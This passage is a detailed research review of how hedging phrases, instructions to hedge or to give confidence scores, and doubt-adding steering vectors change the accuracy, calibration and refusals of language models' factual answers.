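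| "I am not sure but it could be" | 36.3% | 87.5% | 45.2% | 58.3% | 90.3% | 43.3% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it is" | 35.0% | 86.1% | 46.3% | 54.2% | 88.4% | 48.4% |

The columns for factual answers roughly measure how often the model kept its answer, though annotators also accepted partial agreement. Most changes in the answers don't show up in accuracy. After "It must be", accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only 2.2 points, but the model lost about 59 of its 345 correct answers and gained about 81 others, assuming that correct answers stayed correct when the two answers agreed.

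Correct answers survived about twice as often as wrong ones. They also started with higher probability, averaging roughly 88% per token on HotpotQA against 76% for wrong answers. This fits Dutta and colleagues' explanation for compressed models, in which a small disturbance overturns an answer with a small lead. So the phrase probably changes high-probability answers less often. Joo and colleagues don't report survival separately for answers with high and low initial probability, which would test this directly.

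Between a third and a half of the wrong answers did not change, so an unchanged answer can still be false. With the phrase "I am not sure but it could be" on HotpotQA, only about 11% of the answers that changed had been right, so a change is a strong warning that the original answer was wrong. About half of the answers that did not change were right, compared with 34.5% of all answers, so an unchanged answer is more likely to be right but far from certain.

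The finished detector replaces the annotators with a language-inference model, which scores how strongly two answers contradict each other. The researchers tested it on 5,949 HotpotQA and 3,610 NQ-open questions. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the answer after "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Compare with the answer after "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
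| Probability of the usual answer | 0.739 | 0.680 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with eight samples | 0.730 | 0.681 |

On NQ-open, both phrases clearly beat the alternatives. On HotpotQA, the differences are very small, and the doubtful phrase does slightly worse than the answer's probability. The method's main practical advantage is that it needs one extra reply instead of eight and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

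One of the detector's published successes shows how a hedge can lead a model to replace a correct claim. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, the model gave the reference answer, Rachel, Nevada. After the phrase "I am not sure but it could be", it said Las Vegas. The detector accepted the correct original answer only because it mistakenly scored the two answers as consistent.

Phrases of certainty sometimes led the model to withdraw its claim. Asked about the profession of an unnamed person's elder brother, it first answered "Lawyer". With "It must be" added to the prompt, it completed the sentence by saying that it must be impossible to answer without more information. Such replies appeared mainly after phrases of certainty, and they show how the grammar of an opening phrase can lead a model to avoid naming an answer.

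Phrases of doubt and certainty changed answers at similar rates, so the detector may not depend on the phrase's tone. Joo and colleagues did not include a neutral opening such as "It's" or a reworded question, either of which might have identified answers that change easily just as well.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on current models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still gives the original figures, including the 80% spread, and even the 2025 detector study used a model from 2022.

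The closest thing to a retest is *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* by Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026). They gave 35 small models (at most 12 billion parameters) sets of complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and took the statement each model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Then they put "possibly" or "certainly" into every statement and compared accuracy.

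"Possibly" lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and "certainly" by 1.4. "Certainly" lowered it less than "possibly" in 29 of the 35 models, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newest models, "possibly" lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and "certainly" by 0.4. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when statements began "I'm 0% confident that" and by 3.6 when they began "I'm 100% confident that". Some of the drop at 0% may come from models understanding the phrase correctly, since a person can sensibly be 0% confident in a false statement.

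Unlike in the earlier design, the model only ranks finished statements, so it can't ramble or decline, and each lost answer means it chose a different one. "Possibly" therefore does change some claims, but for most of these models the net loss is a few points. The design also leaves out factive verbs, so it can't show whether they still do harm.

Other recent experiments put the phrase in the user's message, where it describes how sure the user is. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gave models claims that contradicted facts they had learned. Weak wording, such as "The capital of France might be London", persuaded them less than other wordings did, and an appeal to authority persuaded them more. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of 15 set-ups, new information moved their stated probabilities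 less when it began "Someone said that" than when it began "Here is something else you learned".

These models give less weight to a statement expressed with doubt, roughly as a person would. Neither study measured whether they also change their own answer when it opens with a hedge. In the 2023 data, the gap between factive and other phrases shrank from 12 points in Davinci to five in GPT-4, so it may be even smaller in the models of 2026.

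## Telling a current model to hedge or to state a confidence score

Chatbot users rarely write the opening words of an answer themselves. They are more likely to tell the model to say when it is unsure, or to ask for a number showing how sure it is. Either request comes before the whole reply, so it could change the answer as well as the tone. An instruction to hedge puts doubt into the sentence that contains the claim, while a request for a score usually leaves that sentence unchanged and adds a number beside it.

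### A plain instruction to hedge

Eikema and colleagues mainly studied training models to hedge, but they first compared two prompts on OLMo2 13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, before training it. In the plain prompt, they asked for "a brief, one sentence long answer". In the hedging prompt, they asked for a "succinct (at most one sentence) and full answer" and told the model to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". They used 932 questions from each of three sets. The hardest set, PopQA, has questions about facts such as the director of a film or a person's birthplace.

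| Question set | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, hedging prompt | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 23.6% | 24.9% | about 12 of 932 |
| Natural Questions | 44.7% | 48.0% | about 31 of 932 |
| TriviaQA | 66.1% | 69.2% | about 29 of 932 |

On these figures, the instruction to hedge did not lower accuracy and may have raised it. The PopQA gain could easily be chance, since a difference of about one point would be typical if a tenth of the answers switched at random between right and wrong. The other two gains are less likely to be chance, but they may have little to do with hedging.

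One reason is the scoring, which accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. Suppose a model's first choice is right 45% of the time and its second choice is right 10% of the time. If it names both in every reply, it scores 55%. Naming the second choice in only a third of its replies would add about 3.3 points, which is the whole gain on Natural Questions, even though its first choice would be right no more often than before. An instruction to hedge invites such replies, because "it was either A or B" is a natural way to express doubt.

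The word "full" may matter too, because only the hedging prompt uses it, and the plain prompt says "brief" instead. If the reference answer is "Robert Louis Stevenson", a reply that says just "Stevenson" fails the test, while one that gives the full name passes. Testing a third prompt that asks for a full answer without mentioning uncertainty would show how much of the gain comes from length, as would counting the names in each reply. The published accuracy figures can't separate these explanations or show how many answers stayed the same.

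In one example of a replaced answer, a PopQA question asked who directed *Two of Us*. The model named Bruce Beresford under the plain prompt but John Henderson under the hedging prompt. It gave the second name "according to IMDb", a film database, and added that it could not confirm this with absolute certainty. The prompt gave it no access to IMDb, so the model made up the attribution.

The model chose the most probable word at every step in both replies, so random sampling can't explain the different name. Nor can the hedge, because the model wrote it after the name. The remaining explanation is the wording of the prompt, though not necessarily the part about uncertainty. The model was probably guessing in any case, since a version that Eikema and colleagues had trained to hedge named four different directors in five printed samples. If Beresford and Henderson are both wrong, neither accuracy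 nor retention would show the change.

Eikema and colleagues measured answer shift between the two prompts on PopQA, but they plot the result without giving an average. They report that switching prompts altered the answers more than one of their two forms of training did, so the small change in PopQA accuracy doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

This measure of answer shift also combines claims that the model replaced, withdrew or made less specific. A second language model decided which replies meant the same thing, and it was instructed to treat "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers, and a suggestion to use Google as different from a name.

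The grouping is also rough. The researchers compared it with their own manual grouping on ten questions, using replies from these same two prompts, and it scored 0.48 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping errors also affect the baseline, which compares the plain prompt with itself, so the gap above the baseline is more trustworthy than the full distance.

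Even so, the instruction made the hedges only slightly more informative. Eikema and colleagues average faithfulness over bands of internal confidence, so that a model can't score well just by sounding confident on questions where its internal confidence is high. A model whose tone is unrelated to its internal confidence scores about 0.5. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 or 0.53 under the plain prompt and between 0.58 and 0.60 under the hedging prompt.

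### More elaborate instructions

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, also found that generic requests to express uncertainty improved faithfulness only slightly across 16 models and ten datasets. They instead used a master prompt to have one language model write instructions telling another to reflect on how sure it is and to express that in its answer. The second model received these as standing instructions before each question. Faithfulness rose by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new replies to those written without the method in 83% of comparisons.

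The 61% is a gain in faithfulness and doesn't show how much accuracy moved or how many answers changed. A model can even raise its faithfulness score by switching to a worse answer. Suppose it flatly states answer A, which conveys a confidence of 1, when its internal confidence is 0.6. The gap is 0.4, so the reply scores 0.6. If the instruction leads it to write "perhaps B" instead, and both its internal confidence in B and the confidence the phrase conveys are 0.3, the reply scores a perfect 1, even though the model had more confidence in A.

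The score also depends on how well a judge model can rate tone. Liu and colleagues put hedges into 300 answers and compared their judge model's ratings with published human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.665, against 0.210 for an earlier scoring prompt. Even with the higher correlation, the judge can still rate a single reply very differently from how a reader would.

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. Its "perhaps" could reliably go with an internal confidence of 0.8, even if people take the word to mean much less. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to answer succinctly and, when unsure, to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence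 in the sentences that contained it.

These values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5, but on other datasets the error rose to 0.26. The ranking of the hedges also changed between datasets. The correlation between rankings from different datasets was 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. Counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.88. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. For most of the others, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged, but not much from which hedge it used.

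Every model in the main comparison was told to hedge, so there are no replies written without that instruction to compare for accuracy. The results show that the hedges carry little information, but not whether asking for them changed any claims.

### From very cautious to very confident

An instruction can also push expressed confidence in a chosen direction. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five prompts that all ask for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 but differ in how cautious they tell the model to be. The table shows how much GPT-3.5's average confidence score changed from the plain prompt, as a range across seven question sets. For these results, the model answered without first reasoning step by step.

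| Prompt | What it adds to the plain request | Change in average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Decisions are important; avoid wrong answers with high confidence; give low confidence on almost everything | −14.7 to −26.0 points |
| Cautious | Decisions are important; avoid wrong answers with high confidence | −0.04 to −1.6 points |
| Confident | Decisions are important; avoid right answers with low confidence | −0.1 to −1.8 points |
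| Very confident | Decisions are important; avoid right answers with low confidence; give high confidence on almost everything | −0.7 to +5.4 points |

Only the very cautious prompt had a large effect. The "confident" prompt was meant to raise stated confidence but lowered it in all seven sets, by about as much as the "cautious" prompt did. Both prompts include a statement that the model is making important decisions, which may have had more effect than the rest of the instruction.

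Even irrelevant text can move a score this much. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before the questions they asked three models. The average confidence score was 8.43 out of 10 without a remark. It rose to 8.65 after nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster, to 8.61 after criticism, such as a complaint that the last answer was full of mistakes, and to 8.81 after praise. A small change in stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed an instruction about confidence.

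On a set of counting problems, the very cautious prompt made GPT-3.5's confidence scores match its accuracy more closely, rather than just lowering them all by the same amount. With the plain prompt, the model gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, the answers that still got 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those that got 10% were right about 10% of the time.

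Whether the answers themselves changed is harder to say, because Zhou, Jin and colleagues give accuracy only for methods that combine all five prompts. SteerConf puts each question to the model five times, once with each prompt, and computes a combined confidence:

combined confidence = μ × a × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean of the five scores, σ is their standard deviation, and a is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. If the scores are 40, 70, 90, 90 and 95, the mean is 77 and the standard deviation is about 20, so the last factor is about 0.79. If four of the five answers agree, the combined confidence is 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.79, or about 49%. The method then uses this figure to choose the final answer from the five replies.

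The next table gives average accuracy over the seven sets when the models reasoned step by step. The last column is the accuracy from taking the most common of the five answers instead of using SteerConf's own rule.

| Model | Plain prompt | SteerConf | Most common of the five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.9% | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |

SteerConf improved calibration but lowered accuracy, especially for GPT-3.5. Most of the loss seems to come from the rule for choosing an answer from the model's five replies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 69.0% under SteerConf, but a vote over the same five replies got 78.5%.

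That result doesn't show that the very cautious prompt leaves accuracy unharmed. Voting over several replies tends to raise accuracy even when the prompt is the same each time, and the vote can still be right when the very cautious prompt has made one of the five replies wrong. Measuring accuracy separately for each of the five prompts, with a second run of the plain prompt for comparison, would test directly whether the very cautious prompt lowers it.

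### Asking only for a score

Most requests for a confidence score include no instruction to be cautious or bold. Three tests from the second half of 2026 checked whether removing such a request from the prompt changed accuracy.

In the August test, Zhang and colleagues used 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and eight tasks with a fixed list of options. About half were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The others were instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow instructions. Accuracy in the table is scaled so that 0 matches guessing and 1 is perfect, so 0.405 means about 70% correct with two options and 55% with four. The researchers used two prompts to ask base models for a confidence score.

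| Models and prompt | Accuracy with score request | Accuracy without | Probability of chosen option with request | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base models, second prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the base models did become less sure internally. On average, the first prompt lowered the probability of the option they chose by almost five percentage points, a change far too consistent to be chance. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it counts only the most probable option. If a user sampled replies instead, the model would give that option about five fewer times in 100.

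The examples in the prompt, rather than the request itself, may have caused the change in the base models. Base models need worked examples to show them the format, and the examples in the first prompt had scores of 5 and 6 out of 10. After two lukewarm answers, a model may write a less decisive third one. The instruction-tuned models, which were given the format in an instruction, showed no significant change in probability.

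The unchanged accuracy may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose their example scores. They tried many on three of the tasks with three of the models, found that the choice affected accuracy, and picked scores that did well on both accuracy and the match between stated and internal confidence. Example scores chosen without such testing might lower accuracy.

The November test is narrower but deals with the answers themselves. *DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that solved all seven puzzles of that year's *Times* Crossword Championship without an error. Clues in these cryptic crosswords are misleading sentences that hide both a definition of the answer and wordplay that spells it out. The system uses several language models, each of which gives a confidence score with its answers, so Chatterjee checked whether asking for the score changed the answers.

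Chatterjee tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on 463 clues from 16 puzzles, comparing two prompts. The full prompt has the model explain the wordplay, draft an answer, give a score with a reason, and give a final answer. The other prompt leaves out the draft answer and the score.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clues that the model finished with both prompts | 322 | 365 |
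| Change in accuracy without the score | 0.00 points | −0.55 points |
| Right answers lost and gained without the score | 2 lost, 2 gained | 7 lost, 5 gained |
| Identical answers with and without the score | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| Identical answers when the same prompt ran twice | 99.7% | 96.7% |

Most studies of hedging lack the data in the last two rows. Claude changed about 4% of its answers when the score request was removed, but it also changed about 3% when the prompt stayed the same, so the 4% is little evidence of an effect. The gap is slightly wider for Gemini, but it amounts to five changed answers against one. Chatterjee also compared two versions that had no draft answer and differed only in the score. Their answers matched on 98.7% of clues for Gemini and 96.8% for Claude.

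The test could detect some prompt changes. When Chatterjee removed the explanation of the wordplay along with the score, Gemini's accuracy fell by 3.9 points on the clues it finished both times. If asking for a score had lowered accuracy by that much, the test would probably have shown it too. But with so few answers changing, the data are still consistent with a true effect of about one point for Gemini and two for Claude.

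The comparison leaves out clues on which a model ran out of time. Gemini ran out of time on 19.9% of clues with the score request and 17.7% without it. If unfinished clues count as failures, removing the request raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 points for Gemini and 1.3 for Claude. Neither gain is significant, but they suggest that the request may take up time the models need, an effect that accuracy on finished clues would not show.

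Crossword clues are also an easy case in one respect, because when these models gave an answer, it was right about 98% of the time for Gemini and 95% for Claude. Answers like that probably have a large lead over the alternatives, which protects them from small disturbances, as it did in the compressed models. In the system's daily runs, 99.8% of Gemini's confidence scores were 90 or above. The test shows that stating high confidence in a good answer does not change the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that is guessing, for example at the director of *Two of Us*.

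The September test covered 48 combinations of model and task. The median change in accuracy was +0.2 points; ignoring direction, the median change was 1.7 points and the largest was 11.4.

### What an unchanged average leaves open

The September median of +0.2 points hides larger changes in accuracy. Half of the combinations moved by at least 1.7 points, some up and others down. Part of that movement is surely chance. If a task has 200 questions and a tenth of the answers switch at random between right and wrong, accuracy will typically move by about 1.5 points. But chance would be very unlikely to produce a change as large as the biggest one, 11.4 points, even among 48 combinations. If the tasks were about that size, the score request probably affected at least one combination, though the typical change may have been only noise.

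The median over 48 combinations is therefore only a starting guess for someone who runs one model on one task. Running the task with and without the request takes little work, as does one repeat run to see how much the results vary by chance.

Even if accuracy on a task doesn't change at all, individual answers may have changed, because gains and losses can cancel or the model can swap one wrong name for another. Zhang and colleagues' tasks leave little room for such swaps, because a model choosing between two options has only one wrong answer available. For the same reason, those tasks can't show whether a model would make a vaguer claim, add a name or refuse to answer. Of the two studies just described, only Chatterjee's compares answers one by one, but its crossword questions leave little room for vagueness, since each answer must be an exact string of letters.

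A model can keep the same answers and accuracy while stating confidence scores that are nearly meaningless. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, the average correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer was only 0.135 across individual questions.

Confidence scores can still be useful for combining many replies. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano on the eight classification tasks and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when they didn't ask for confidence and counted every vote equally, and 78.3% when they asked for a score and weighted each vote in proportion to it. The weighting may explain the gain, but asking for a score could also have changed the replies. An unweighted vote over the replies with scores would have separated the two effects.

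### Why a score may disturb answers less than a hedge

The evidence so far fits the idea that asking for a confidence score changes a model's answers less than asking it to hedge, but no study here tested both requests on the same model and questions. Eikema and colleagues found gains of one to three points from a hedging prompt, using free-form replies and lenient grading. The tests of score requests used short answers and stricter formats, so some of the apparent difference between hedges and scores may come from how the answers were graded.

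There are still good reasons to expect a difference between hedging and giving a score. The first is that a hedge has to fit into a sentence with the claim. The model can write "probably A", but it can also write "A or B", "someone like A" or "it is unclear who", and each of those changes the claim. With a score, the model can put all its doubt into the number and leave the answer as it is. SteerConf's prompts give the answer its own place in the reply and tell the model to write only the answer there, not a complete sentence.

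Putting the confidence score after the answer also helps. Zhang and colleagues use this order, so the model chooses its answer before it writes anything about confidence. Even a numerical score can affect the answer if it comes first. In Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto's phrase experiments, accuracy fell when the answer began with a claim to be 0% or 100% sure.

Chatterjee's results complicate this a little, because the score in the full crossword prompt comes before the final answer. But both models have probably settled on a solution before they give the score, since they reason at length before writing any of the reply and then write a draft answer first. Moving the answer to the top of the reply, ahead of the explanation and the score, made no significant difference for either model.

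A neutral request for a score lets the model report whatever confidence it has, and Gemini nearly always reported 90 or more. An instruction to hedge or be very cautious instead pushes expressed confidence down, and a model may respond to the general idea of caution by changing or withholding its answer. A fair comparison for a hedging instruction would therefore also push scores down, either with a prompt like SteerConf's very cautious one or by changing the model's internal activations. The three tests of neutral requests can't show whether answers would stay the same when scores are pushed down.

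A direct test would ask one model the same questions with a plain prompt, a request for a confidence score, a request for a deliberately low score, and an instruction to hedge. It would then compare the claims under each of the last three with those from the plain prompt. If hedging changed more claims than the low score did, the hedged wording would be the likely cause. If both changed about as many, the instruction to be cautious would be the better explanation.

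## Steering vectors that add hedging language

Researchers with access to a model's internals can make it sound less sure without changing the prompt. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model runs.

Researchers build a steering vector by running the model on two sets of inputs, one where it shows some behaviour and one where it doesn't. They average the activations in each set at a chosen layer and token position, then subtract one average from the other. Averaging mostly cancels out the quirks of individual inputs, leaving the consistent difference between the two sets.

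Suppose activations had only two numbers. If they average (5, 2) when the model hedges and (2, −2) when it doesn't, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the vector r = (0.6, 0.8). The model then runs with

h ← h + α × r

where h stands for the activations and α is the strength. With α = 2, activations of (1, 1) become (2.2, 2.6). A negative α pushes them the other way.

The simplest method in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses one pair of prompts and adds the vector at a single token. A more common method averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model writes, including the answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that steering works well for some behaviours but is unreliable or even counterproductive for others.

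### A vector for expressed doubt

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a vector, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature, for expressed doubt (one minus expressed confidence). They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open.

To find questions that made a model sound doubtful, they gave it almost the same hedging prompt that Eikema and colleagues used and sampled several answers to each question. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated how doubtful each answer sounded. They then computed the difference in average activations between the questions with the most doubtful answers and those with the least doubtful answers. The activations come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

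From the middle layers onward, the two groups of questions separated clearly, and the vectors from the three question sets pointed in similar directions. Adding the vector made answers sound more doubtful, subtracting it made them sound less doubtful, and both effects grew with the strength used. A vector built from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets. The effect was much smaller in Qwen than in the other models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's larger activations, which make a vector of length 1 a relatively small change.

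In their example about the rivers around Manhattan, steering made the model hedge at lower strengths and stop making a correct claim at high strength. Without steering, the model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river. At a strength of 0.14, it said it was uncertain but still named the Harlem, adding that people sometimes consider it a strait. At 0.70, it again hedged and named the river. At 1.4, it replied, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify the name of the third river."

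### Setting the strength for each question

Adding the same amount of doubt to every answer would make correct answers sound doubtful too. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each question, using semantic entropy as their measure of how unsure the model is internally. They sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

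Of ten replies to the question of when McDonald's had sold a million burgers, four declined to give a date, three named a year in the 1950s, and the other three each formed a separate group. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy H is about 1.42. The grouping was loose, since it put 1954 and 1955 together. It also treats a refusal as a meaning, so a model that refuses all ten times scores 0, as does a model that gives one answer every time.

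The steering strength is the gap between this entropy, divided by its maximum, and the model's expressed doubt:

α = H / ln 10 − expressed doubt

The McDonald's question has a scaled entropy of 0.62, so if the replies had an average doubt of 0.2, the strength would be 0.62 − 0.2 = 0.42. Negative results are set to zero, so the method can only add doubt.

Ji and colleagues also set a maximum strength for each model: 0.4 for Mistral, 1.0 for the small Llama, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B, which they added for this experiment. The formula as written can't give more than 1, so the two highest limits would have no effect. They presumably rescaled the gap for those two models, but they don't describe doing so.

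The method steers only the answers that a detector flags as probably wrong, so the number of correct answers that remain after steering depends on the detector as well as the vector. The detector combines semantic entropy with expressed doubt, and its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for the three smaller models.

### Where the confident errors went

Confident errors fell by an average of 29.6% across the four models, with relative falls ranging from 21% for Llama-3.1-70B to 38% for Mistral. Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to express nuanced doubt in an answer instead of abstaining. But a confident error can disappear either because the model hedges its wrong answer or because it stops giving a wrong answer, usually by refusing.

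Mistral on PopQA had by far the largest drop in confident errors, from 58.2% of questions to 26.7%, or 31.5 points. All errors, hedged or not, fell from 58.2% to 32.5%. So 25.7 of the 31.5 points came from wrong answers the model no longer gave, and only 5.8 from wrong answers it now hedged. Refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6%, while correct answers fell from 26.4% to 23.9%.

The table gives the same breakdown for every model and question set, calculated from the published rates. All figures are percentage points.

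| Model and questions | Fall in confident errors | Wrong answers no longer given | Wrong answers now hedged | Change in correct answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 14.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −3.0 | +10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 12.1 | 10.5 | 1.6 | −2.5 | +13.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 10.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 | −0.9 | +4.3 |
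| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | 11.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 | −2.3 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 31.5 | 25.7 | 5.8 | −2.5 | +28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 14.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 14.8 | 5.1 | 9.7 | −0.3 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 11.2 | 6.5 | 4.7 | −1.7 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, NQ-Open | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
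| Llama-3.1-70B, PopQA | 13.4 | 6.2 | 7.2 | −2.2 | +8.4 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, about half of the fall came from wrong answers no longer given and about half from hedging. Over all twelve rows, the shares were about 54% and 46%. The split depends heavily on the questions. Answers no longer given accounted for about 72% of the fall on PopQA, the hardest set, but only about 30% on TriviaQA.

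The extra refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. For Mistral on PopQA, refusals rose by 28.2 points, while correct answers fell by a net 2.5 points. Among the questions Mistral did answer, the share it got right rose from 31% to 42%. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might welcome that. But steering mainly made the model withdraw claims rather than change the tone in which it made them.

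These are net figures, so answer retention for Mistral on PopQA is at most 90.5% (23.9 divided by 26.4). Ji and colleagues also don't report how often one wrong name replaced another. Such replacements can be very common with steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), vectors meant to make a model's answers to medical questions more accurate changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but no steering method reliably improved accuracy. The rate for hedging vectors could be very different because they target doubt rather than correctness.

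Ji and colleagues also report that expressed doubt matched semantic entropy better after steering. They counted how often one was high while the other was low, and this disagreement fell by an average of 28.4%. Refusals probably contribute to this too, because the judge gives them the maximum doubt. Before steering, Llama-3.1-8B's "incorrect" replies on PopQA had an average doubt of 0.61, even though its wrong answers were nearly all confident. That average makes sense if "incorrect" includes refusals, which made up 56% of the replies that weren't correct.

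### How much a random vector achieves

As a control, Ji and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors at the same strengths, again only on answers the detector had flagged. Many studies of tone omit this step.

| Questions | Confident errors before | With random vectors | With the doubt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

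On NQ-Open, the random vectors produced 5.0 of the 14.0 points. The other 9.0 points are good evidence that the vector's direction matters. On TriviaQA, the random vectors produced 3.2 of the 4.3 points. The other 1.1 points amount to about 11 questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Averaged over the three sets, the doubt vector cut this model's confident errors by 31% from the original level, but by about 21% from the level with random vectors.

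Random vectors barely changed the average doubt in incorrect replies, so it's not obvious why they should help at all. One possible reason is that most of the answers flagged for steering are wrong, so almost any disturbance will change more wrong answers than right ones.

The scoring may also have contributed. Ji and colleagues treat every original error as confident, because hedged answers were rare before steering. After steering, they count an error as confident only if the doubt it expresses is below a cut-off. Original errors that were already mildly hedged would therefore look like improvements with any vector. Correctness and refusal rates for the random runs and a rerun of the flagged questions with no vector would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives neither.

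The full method also has to sample ten answers per question to measure entropy. A version that needs less compute uses linear probes, simple models that predict entropy and doubt from the activations at the end of the question. This version reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors to 22.3% on TriviaQA, 28.5% on NQ-Open and 29.7% on PopQA. It achieved most of the full method's reduction on NQ-Open, but only about a third of it on PopQA and a quarter on TriviaQA.

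### Why some correct answers disappeared

Steering lowered the share of correct answers in all twelve rows, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Ji and colleagues explain that these losses occur when a correct answer has high semantic entropy and the steering makes the model abstain. They attribute this to noise in the entropy measure, because sampled answers can agree on the main point but differ in the details.

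The paper's example is a question about which horse won the 2013 Grand National. It prints four sampled replies, which all correctly name Auroras Encore but disagree about the jockey and the finishing time. Some also add the trainer or the winning margin. The question got an entropy of 1.83, or about 0.79 on the scale from 0 to 1, which would suggest that the model had little idea which horse won. After steering, the model said it couldn't name the winner because it had no access to real-time data, even though the race had been held years earlier.

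This explanation is convincing for the Grand National example, and the remedy would be to compare only the part of each reply that answers the question. But the explanation probably doesn't cover every loss, because a model can also be unsure of a correct answer, and in that case the method is meant to add doubt. The paper gives only this one example and no count, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from each cause.

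The example also shows a problem that a better entropy measure would not fix. Steering made the model refuse to answer. Even if the model had been unsure about the horse, a method meant to add nuance should have produced "I think it was Auroras Encore".

### Does the vector mean "hedge" or "I don't know this"?

Ji and colleagues built the vector by comparing the model's activations on different questions, which may explain why it causes so many refusals. The questions that drew doubtful replies were probably more obscure, and the model probably knew less about them. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that runs through the whole set, so the vector may represent a lack of knowledge as well as hedging.

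The scoring makes it more likely that the vector points from flat answers towards refusals. In the judge model's instructions, an example answer that begins "I think" gets a doubt score of 0.2, one that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets 0.4, one that offers two possible episodes of a television series gets 0.5, and one in which the model says it doesn't know gets 1.0. In the main experiments, the doubtful set contains questions with a score of at least 0.9. If the judge followed its examples, hedged answers are very unlikely to have scored that high, so most of the set must be questions that the model declined to answer. Hedges would then appear when the vector was added too weakly to produce a refusal, which fits the Manhattan example well.

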